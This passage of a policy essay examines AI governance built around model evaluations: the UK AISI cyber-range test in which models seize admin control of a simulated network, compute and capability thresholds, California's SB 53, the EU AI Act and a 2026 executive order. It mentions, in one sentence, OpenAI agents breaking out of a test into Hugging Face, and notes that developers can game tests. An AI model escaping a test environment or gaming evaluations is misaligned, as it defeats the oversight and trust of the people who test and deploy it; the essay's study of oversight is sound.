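# Evaluation-centred AI governance and the neglect of institutional capacity

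## The criticism and the terms it uses

Governments that want to oversee advanced artificial intelligence have put much of their effort into testing it. They have set up public laboratories to examine new models and encouraged companies to name in advance the test results that would make them act. Critics of this approach mostly accept that the tests are useful. But they argue that politicians and officials were drawn to test results because these are easy to read and compare, and neglected things that are harder to score: people inside government who understand the technology, clear rules about who answers for a decision, and preparation for an emergency.

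The argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do or tends to do.

### One evaluation, from set-up to result

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of a test called Zero Energy. The test took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security reported in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) that the network had separate corporate, management and research sections, automated protection on its machines, and no deliberately planted way in. The model under test started with a connection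 to the network but no login for the company's systems. It was told only to gain administrator control of the Windows machines in the research section, not how to do it.

Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The five hours in the headlines was a quick run for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

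The test conditions matter as much as the score. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a badly configured router gave the models an easier start than the designers intended. UK AISI nonetheless described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or better supporting software might have improved it. That description is compatible with the easier conditions if it refers to the models' skill rather than their chances against a well-defended company. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, similarly warned that the result should not be taken as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The NCSC still told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

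Other evaluations measure people as well as models. In an uplift study, researchers give novices or students an AI system and check whether it helps them with a potentially harmful task. CAISI, the American counterpart of UK AISI, put draft guidance on such studies out for comment in November 2026, under the title NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (NIST is the standards agency that houses CAISI. "SI" is the US government's new term for AI, of which more below.)

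The critics use "legibility" to mean how easily an outsider, such as a minister or a voter, can read and compare something. Test scores are highly legible. For example, UK AISI reported that on an earlier and easier simulated attack, one version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. An outsider can rank those results without knowing what either model did.

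### Thresholds

An evaluation score becomes part of governance once someone has said in advance what action it would trigger. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government has said it will act. Developers set theirs in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link evaluation results to safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a cybersecurity level called "Critical", which covers the ability to devise and carry out new attacks on protected targets without human help. According to Anews, researchers at UK AISI, a public laboratory, said the Zero Energy results supported the conclusion that both of OpenAI's Astra models had reached this level.

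A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. It is cruder, but nobody has to run a test to apply it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes "systemic risk" in a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A developer can work out that figure before there is a model to test, but computation is only a proxy for ability. The Act also requires developers to evaluate models above the threshold, so testing is still needed.

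### The AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. The American one grew out of a 2023 agreement between the Biden administration and the heads of leading AI companies, according to *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* by Rob Reich (2025), a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the US institute from April 2024 to January 2025. The companies agreed to voluntarily open their newest models to testing before release, chiefly for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. Britain had already announced its own institute. Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American one, whose main purpose was to design and run the tests the companies had already agreed to.

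According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British institute's broader mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Three years later its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that staff had expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer. It is fairer to see this as the institute carrying out its mission than as a failure, because the surprise came inside a simulated network and the NCSC could warn people about it.

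Other countries quickly copied the model. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counts seven more with institutes by November 2025: the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. An international network had begun a year earlier with ten government members. The early British, American and Japanese institutes focused on safety evaluations and had no regulatory powers, according to a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, summarised in the law firm Burges Salmon's *AI Safety Institutes*. UK AISI has stressed that its tests are not "government safety certificates"; they give governments evidence for deciding whether, when and how to intervene. Reich recalls that the American staff also took pains to say that their tests did not certify safety, because they feared companies would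 treat a completed test as if it did.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*. Later that year the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the Commerce Department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

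Testing continued through all of this. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its official task list, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, still consists largely of evaluations, under voluntary agreements with companies. The international network began as a network of AI Safety Institutes, but its name no longer mentions safety. NIST reports that it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

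### Institutional capacity

The other half of the criticism concerns institutional capacity, meaning the staff, knowledge, legal powers, money and routines that let a public body carry out its task. The usual starting point is *What Is Governance?* (2013), in which the political scientist Francis Fukuyama complained that researchers had spent decades on the institutions that limit power and very little time on the executive branch and its officials, who use it. Fukuyama defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, and says capacity consists of resources and the professionalism of the staff. One of his examples is developing countries' central banks, which were far better run in the early 2000s than before the debt crises of the 1980s. He gives part of the credit to better-trained staff.

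Fukuyama distinguishes capacity from autonomy, the discretion that political leaders give officials over how to do their job. Officials with too little autonomy are paralysed by rules, while those with too much start choosing the goals as well as the methods. The right amount depends on capacity, since a competent agency can make good use of discretion that an incompetent or corrupt one would abuse. He also insists that capacity varies within a single state, and notes that Brazil is known for "islands of excellence" that a national average would hide. Similarly, a country could have a superb AI testing laboratory and a ministry in which nobody can use its results.

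In the debate over AI, capacity usually means expertise, accountability structures and crisis readiness, a division that is not Fukuyama's. Expertise, which is closest to his professionalism, means having officials who understand the technology well enough to judge evidence about it. Accountability structures are the rules that determine who must explain a decision, to whom, and with what consequences. Fukuyama deliberately left democratic accountability out of his definition of governance so that scholars could investigate whether democracy improves administration instead of assuming it. Crisis readiness, which has no separate place in his scheme, is a set of response capabilities, meaning specific actions a government can take in an emergency, such as ordering a data centre to shut down a model.

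A government can have any of these without the others. In the Zero Energy example, an official needs expertise to see why the misconfigured router matters. Accountability structures determine which minister has to tell Parliament what the government did about the result. Readiness means being able to stop a model that is doing the same thing to a real company. The NCSC responded by publishing advice, which draws on expertise but does not test accountability structures or readiness.

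### Two statements of the criticism

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made an early and forceful version of this criticism in *Safety first?*, published on 17 May 2024, shortly before the second AI summit in Seoul. After speaking to dozens of people working on evaluations, it concluded that evaluation had become the dominant approach at the new safety institutes and could not show whether an AI product was safe in use. Developers could game the tests, for instance by training a model on the test questions. A small change to a product could undo safety features, so a result for one version might not hold for the next. The deepest objection was that a model's safety depends partly on how and where it is used. Drug regulators know roughly how patients will take a drug, but a general-purpose model may be built into almost any product.

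The essay was equally critical of the institutes' legal position. Three of the four major developers had reportedly failed to give UK AISI the early access it wanted, and UK AISI could not block a release. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted UK AISI to work with sector regulators, backed by new legal powers to demand access and stop unsafe products.

Some of this criticism is out of date. In May 2026 CAISI announced further testing agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it says that developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. That kind of access was missing in 2024. The complaint about powers has held up better. In August 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute was still pressing the British government on what powers of intervention regulators would have under a planned AI bill, as MLex reported in *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety,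 think tank says* (2025). But the essay went too far in claiming that testing is meaningful only if a regulator can refuse approval. The Zero Energy result changed the advice that British organisations received without anyone needing the power to block GPT-6.2 Astra.

The second statement is the Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, which the Washington think tank published in July 2026 after a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva. It argues that trust and safety cannot be reduced to model testing. It calls testing essential but lists many other needs, including privacy, incident reporting and public oversight. It also argues that governments keep issuing principles without building the institutions to put them into practice. Its proposed remedies include common standards for reporting AI incidents, shared methods and data, and regular checks on whether countries have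 the capacity to carry out the strategies they adopt.

This essay mainly criticises the accumulation of declarations and frameworks, although people sometimes cite it as an attack on evaluations. It says that thinking of safety in terms of evaluations has become fashionable, but offers no evidence on how far this has shaped policy. It also argues that the safety institutes should grow into a wider public infrastructure, which makes these testing bodies the place to start building capacity rather than an obstacle to it.

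### Three claims that need different evidence

The criticism set out at the start combines three claims, and neither essay makes all of them. A reader can accept one claim and reject another.

One claim is that policy centres on evaluations. It could be settled by examining mandates, laws, budgets and staff time. The record of the safety institutes gives it some support, but a body created to test models can be expected to spend its time testing them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's remark about a dominant approach concerned these institutes, and extending it to governments as a whole requires examining everything else they do about AI. Even CAISI does more than evaluate models, since NIST lists guidance from it on incident readiness and response during AI training and evaluation.

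The claim about legibility is harder to establish because it concerns motive. Scores are easy to read, but that does not show that officials chose testing for that reason. Reich believes the voluntary testing scheme was not difficult to negotiate because it suited the companies, which could say they were not evaluating themselves and could hope for some protection if a disaster led to lawsuits. On that account, officials chose testing because nobody important objected to it. Deciding between the explanations would require records of what officials considered and turned down, or cases in which they passed over an equally agreeable policy whose results were harder to count. If legibility is the cause, a good published measure of institutional capacity might draw money and attention towards that capacity. If company consent is the cause, such a measure would change little, because companies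 have less reason to welcome a stronger regulator than a friendly laboratory.

The critics' last claim is that the emphasis on testing causes capacity to suffer. Evidence that governments lack experts or emergency plans shows a shortage but not its cause. The critics also need some reason to think that the money, people or political attention would otherwise have gone into capacity. The United States is a difficult case for them, because it spends so little on testing that this spending is unlikely to explain any neglect of the rest of its capacity. CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

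## How a test result is meant to lead to action

One way to check whether policy centres on evaluations is to read what the rules require. Most follow the same sequence. A developer comes under the law because of the computation it uses or the revenue it earns. Someone then tests the model and compares the result with a threshold, and the developer adds safeguards and publishes or reports what it has done. The laws set strict requirements for some of these steps and leave others almost entirely to the developer.

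The EU AI Act and California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, are already in force. The EU Act is broader, and developers can sign an accompanying code of practice to show that they comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the thinking behind SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, follow the Californian design. The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, but an executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme.

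### Which models count

In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. California's threshold is 10^26, and most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

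Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations. That is eight times the EU threshold, so the EU presumes systemic risk and the company must test the model. But it is only 80% of California's threshold, so SB 53 does not treat the model as a frontier model, however dangerous it may be. The same would be true in New York and Illinois wherever their definitions copy California's. The federal order, Executive Order 14409, contains no computation threshold.

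Suppose the company keeps training before release and spends another 3 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The model is therefore above California's threshold too. The EU Act's recitals likewise count fine-tuning and other work meant to improve a model before release, so a developer cannot avoid either law's threshold by splitting its training into stages.

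The example is realistic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic had since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so these models stay below 10^26 even under California's broad way of counting.

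A reply on the same page points out that "most" means Anthropic's largest models could have used more. This matters because a single model above SB 53's compute threshold makes a company a "frontier developer". A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, but it does not have to publish a report each time it releases a smaller model.

Anthropic itself thinks California's threshold of 10^26 FLOPs is too high. ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that its co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on that figure alone could miss capable models. McCandlish added that the threshold had already left out the most serious incident of the year, in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test in July and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said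 the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, while *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) found it reportable in Europe. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a trigger of 10^25 for large developers, which would cover the model in the example. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

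Even a crude trigger for action needs officials who can tell when it is out of date. In the findings of SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators warn that models behind the frontier or from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The law also directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year (California Governor's Office, 2025).

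Other measures of training have the same weakness. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace themselves partly by "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins (lower is better). Kaplan's reply, reported in ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, compared two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on Anthropic's index of capabilities (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. This is a problem for critics of evaluations, because the obvious remedy for a bad proxy is to test what the finished model can do.

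### Who has to test

The EU Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make it misbehave), and to assess and reduce the risks. Developers who sign the more detailed code of practice set risk levels in advance, test against them, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The AI Office then has to judge whether the tests were good enough. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to run its own evaluations, impose fines, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

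SB 53 is much looser. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* notes that the law has no fixed testing requirements and no certification before release. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it looks for catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A developer could describe a fairly weak test, run it faithfully and stay within the law. According to Singer and colleagues, one of the questions California has to settle as it implements the law is how detailed these frameworks need to be.

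Government laboratories test models under separate, voluntary arrangements. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI's latest agreements let it examine models before and after release, including in classified settings. But neither the EU Act nor SB 53 attaches any duty to a result from CAISI or UK AISI. If either laboratory finds something alarming, the response depends on the developer's own policy or on officials deciding to use some other power.

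### If-then commitments

The developer's own policy usually rests on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a model shows a stated capability. Under a typical commitment, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer will make sure that users cannot easily get that help from it, delaying release if necessary. The best-known statement of the idea is Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The practice predates the paper, since Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023.

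Tying action to a capability threshold removes the need to forecast when the dangerous capability will arrive. People who disagree about whether it is two years away or twenty can still agree on what to do when it comes. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) accept this advantage in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, but argue that the approach increases the demands on governments, which have to know well beforehand who will act and with what authority, resources and expertise. They also see no reliable way at present to confirm that a developer's model has crossed a threshold.

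One problem is that developers use different thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording used by the three leading companies. On cyber attacks, OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that can automate complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important software flaws. Google DeepMind's threshold covers a model that gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic had no cyber threshold. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold because of what it can do, but stay below Google DeepMind's because that threshold depends on how much harm is expected to result.

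Two releases in April 2026 show the effect. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, restricted some of the model's abilities to approved users through a "Trusted Access" programme, and published the test results. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on UK AISI's earlier simulated attack, yet the result triggered no requirement in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic was still free to limit the release, but outsiders could not hold it to any promise to do so.

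### What a threshold needs besides a score

Anterola and colleagues try to put cyber thresholds on a common scale, the harm that a model can be expected to add. For each kind of attack, the expected yearly harm is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. They calculate this with and without AI, take the difference and add up the differences for all kinds of attack. They then multiply the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and lower for restricted access. It can be above 1 for a model that anyone can download.

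Under the paper's central assumptions, public access to a leading model adds about $68 billion of harm a year. Restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring that harm below $1 billion. I would not put any weight on the exact figures, and neither does the paper.

The inputs are the researchers' own estimates, and the total leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. It also adds up a year of mostly small crimes, whereas SB 53's $1 billion refers to a single incident. The structure of the sum is more useful than its result. A test like UK AISI's helps estimate only P. The number of attacks and the harm they do must come from crime surveys and incident records. The release factor depends on how well the developer screens customers and catches misuse, which someone would have to audit. Most of the information needed to turn a score into an estimate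 of harm therefore comes from institutions outside the laboratory.

The paper also proposes a simpler minimum standard that all companies could share. Any model that completes UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack even once, within a set computing budget, would need stronger safeguards. Both April models would have met that condition. But no existing body could enforce the standard, because SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared standard.

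For biological weapons, the researchers could not propose a working minimum. The companies' lower thresholds are similar in that all three concern help for people with limited expertise or resources, but no accepted test covers the whole process of making and using a weapon. Anthropic's trials, which come closest, found that Claude Opus 4.5 improved participants' scores by a factor of 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. The trials were small and were reported without confidence intervals, so a reader cannot tell whether the true factor was above or below 2.

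### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed considerably in 2026. The previous version said that cyber capabilities might pose serious risks but that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0, published in February, dropped the category without settling the question. Anthropic still runs cyber evaluations, but the policy does not commit it to any safeguard based on the results. By version 3.2, in April, the policy also no longer specified in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a chemical or biological threshold. The standard is now "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophe. The decision is now made in the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model.

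There is a reasonable case for letting a company use judgement when it applies its thresholds. Anthropic said that, on a literal reading, many models already gave "significant help" of the kind its upper biological threshold describes, and that this reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address. A company that followed the wording mechanically would have acted on the wrong models. But when companies use judgement, an outsider can no longer take a published score, look up the policy and work out what has to happen next.

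A dispute arose in November 2026 over whether Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish replied that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had unusually good access, and Anthropic deserves credit for granting it, but the company still decided for itself whether its commitment had been triggered.

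### Safeguards and disclosure

SB 53 gives these promises some legal force. Once a large developer has published a framework, the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if the developer does not comply with it. But the developer writes the framework and can rewrite it. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies undisclosed changes to such documents by comparing earlier and later wording. One developer had promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk level, and later allowed release once safeguards had reduced the risk. Another threshold first covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, so a test before release could trigger it. The later version covers only a model that "has been used" that way, so it cannot be triggered until that use has happened.

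California's SB 53 makes it harder for a large developer to change its safety framework unnoticed, because it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments in that report, and must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These disclosures help officials oversee developers only if the state employs people who can check them.

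### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. His predecessor's order had required reports on models above 10^26 operations (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026), whereas the new order's threshold is based on capability. Section 3 gives several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The order does not mention CAISI, though it gives CAISI's parent body, NIST, a consultative role.

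The departments must also design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The partners may receive the model well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*; the White House had postponed the signing over worries about American competitiveness.

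Section 3 of the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The order also does not specify what should happen if the government finds a serious danger during its 30 days. Officials could warn the developer and start repairing vulnerable systems, but they would need another legal power to stop a release.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless sees significant new institutional machinery in the order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises concerns about the machinery's design, because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It recommends independent assessment by federally funded research centres and published criteria for choosing trusted partners. Both the benchmark and the threshold are classified, so the scheme also fits poorly with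 the idea that governments test models because outsiders can easily read the scores.

### Duties that do not depend on tests

The claim that policy centres on evaluations is too strong if taken literally. Of the two laws in force, only the EU Act requires developers to test their models. Much of what SB 53 requires does not depend on evaluations, including incident reports, whistleblower protection and the internal governance systems that Brookings lists among the law's main elements. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The companies' own policies also focus less on thresholds than their reputation suggests. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR survey of 12 such policies, which found capability thresholds in 9 and accountability mechanisms in all 12.

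Executive Order 14409 is another counterexample. Section 2, which precedes the provisions on model testing, directs agencies to strengthen their own networks, set up a clearinghouse with industry to find and repair software flaws, and expand the government's hiring of cybersecurity specialists. These measures build institutional capacity, though the order makes them all subject to available funding.

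A narrower version of the criticism still holds. SB 53's central duty is the safety framework, which would have little content without tests. Most of the duties that do not depend on tests also fall on companies, and they give governments information but not the people to use it. In the table, "partly" means that a duty uses test results but also involves other work.

| Law or order | Duty | Depends on tests? |
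|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission when a model passes 10^25 operations | No |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Partly |
| EU AI Act | Protect the model with adequate cybersecurity | No |
| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents | No |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Partly |
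| California SB 53 | Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Partly |
| California SB 53 | Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Partly |
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | No |
| California SB 53 | Protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | Partly |
| New York RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents | No |
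| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | Partly |
| Executive Order 14409 | Government: run classified cyber benchmarks and designate covered models | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers: give early access to covered models (voluntary) | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | Government: strengthen networks, coordinate software repairs, expand hiring | No |

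## Why policy favours what can be scored

Much of what governments now ask about frontier AI can be answered with a number, such as a count of operations or a success rate. Critics explain this in several ways. Most of their ideas are older than the technology and come from sources as varied as Prussian forestry and American election results. The explanations differ in some of their predictions, so they can be checked against the rules and institutions that governments have built.

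### Making things readable from a distance

The term "legibility" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who made it a central idea of *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott writes that early states knew very little about their subjects' wealth, land or even names, so their interventions were often crude. Officials gradually introduced permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers, which let them tax and conscript people they had never met. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound, he points out that local names work very well for people who know the place, but a "stranger" who has to identify people in many places needs official ones. A minister reading about a new AI model is a stranger in this sense. The engineers who trained it know far more about it, but much of what they know is hard to pass on.

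Scott's best-known example is forestry in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials there saw a forest mainly as a source of revenue, and reduced it to the value of the timber it could yield in a year. To estimate this, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They put a nail in every tree and counted the nails they had left. Later foresters compiled tables that let them work out a forest's yield at their desks. The tables left out the fodder, fruit and medicinal bark that peasants took from the same trees.

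Up to this point the foresters had only simplified, which Scott regards as necessary for almost any analysis. The damage came when they replanted the forests to suit the tables, growing few species (often just Norway spruce) in straight rows of trees the same age. The first crop, which could take eighty years to mature, did extremely well, but the second did much worse, and the harm took about a century to show clearly.

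Scott's forest example supports a narrower worry about AI than critics usually draw from it. Harm would come if governments shaped their institutions around what laboratories can test, for example by hiring only people who know how to run evaluations. Running Zero Energy does no harm, just as counting trees did none. The example also shows that good early results are weak evidence that a narrow measure is safe to rely on. But Scott offers it as a parable, and UK AISI cannot remake OpenAI's models as the Prussian state could remake its forests.

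### Numbers as protection against critics

Scott explains why officials at the centre want simple measures, and the historian Theodore Porter explains why they might want numbers in particular, even when expert judgement would serve them better. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), which restates the argument of his book *Trust in Numbers*, Porter says that people adopt strict quantitative rules when they lack outsiders' trust. Professions with secure reputations can rely on judgement, while those open to attack need calculations to defend their decisions.

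His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and canals. From 1936 the law required it to show that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded the costs. At first the calculations could be loose, because the members of Congress who checked them wanted projects for their own districts. Then electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business, sent people to the hearings to challenge the figures in detail.

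The Corps had even more trouble with a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation. Both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, and under a presidential directive the choice depended on the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control. The agencies used different methods and got different answers. They fought for more than a decade, and the government eventually pushed both towards uniform methods, which took away some of their independence.

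This explanation plausibly fits the AI safety institutes, which are new and cannot compel anyone. Their staff can cite a score when a company or a minister objects. Porter also describes how American auditors avoided giving opinions on a firm's soundness, partly because investors might sue if a favourable opinion proved wrong. Similar caution may help to explain why the institutes publish scores but refuse to certify that a model is safe.

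Anthropic's policy fits the theory as the opposite case. No outsider could stop the company from rewriting its own thresholds, and it moved away from fixed evaluations towards judgement. Executive Order 14409 fits less well, because the NSA is neither new nor weak. The classified scores might still settle arguments between departments, as the Kings River figures were supposed to, but the order leaves the final decision to the NSA's director.

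### How measured work crowds out the rest

Neither Scott nor Porter shows that attention to tests takes attention away from anything else. The standard argument for that comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. For example, if a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, the teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching writing.

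In the model's starkest case, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. The job is worthless to the owner without that attention, and the builder cares only about pay and total effort. Any bonus for finishing on time draws all the builder's effort towards speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum and relies on the builder's willingness to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

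The following example is an illustration and not an estimate. An agency splits 10 units of effort between tests, t, and preparation for an emergency, p. The public value of its work is √(tp), so tests are worth nothing without preparation, and the reverse. The agency cares about public value but also gets an extra reward, w, for each unit of visible testing, perhaps in the form of press coverage. It therefore maximises

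√(tp) + wt, where t + p = 10

Setting the derivative to zero gives t = 5 + 5w/√(1 + w²), and a public value of 5/√(1 + w²).

| Extra reward for tests (w) | Tests (t) | Preparation (p) | Public value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 7.24 | 2.76 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 8.54 | 1.46 | 3.54 |

The agency works equally hard in all three cases, yet in the last one the public loses 29% of the value. When the bias is small (w = 0.1), the agency moves half a unit of effort into testing and public value falls by only 0.5%. Critics therefore have to show that the bias towards tests exists and is large.

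The result depends heavily on the fixed total of 10. If visible tests attracted new money, giving the agency about 14.1 units to spend when w is 1, public value would return to 5, although preparation would still get only 2.1 units. The result also depends on the formula for public value. If tests and preparation could replace each other, so that public value was t + p, the agency could put everything into tests without reducing public value.

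Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for tasks that make each other easier. When the employer can measure only the first of two tasks, the best reward for it has the same sign as

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of doing a little more of the measured and the unmeasured task. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and is positive. C₁₂ is how much harder it gets to do more of one task as the worker does more of the other. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, C₁₂ is positive and the reward for the measured task should be smaller than if the tasks were unrelated, perhaps negative. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be larger. A testing laboratory whose staff learn things that would be useful in an emergency would be an example of the second case.

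They also show that an employer should give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the measurable tasks does not draw anyone away from the others. Setting up a separate testing institute follows this advice if another body is responsible for preparing for emergencies. But testing and preparation can still compete for money when ministers divide it between the two bodies.

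### Who pays for preparation

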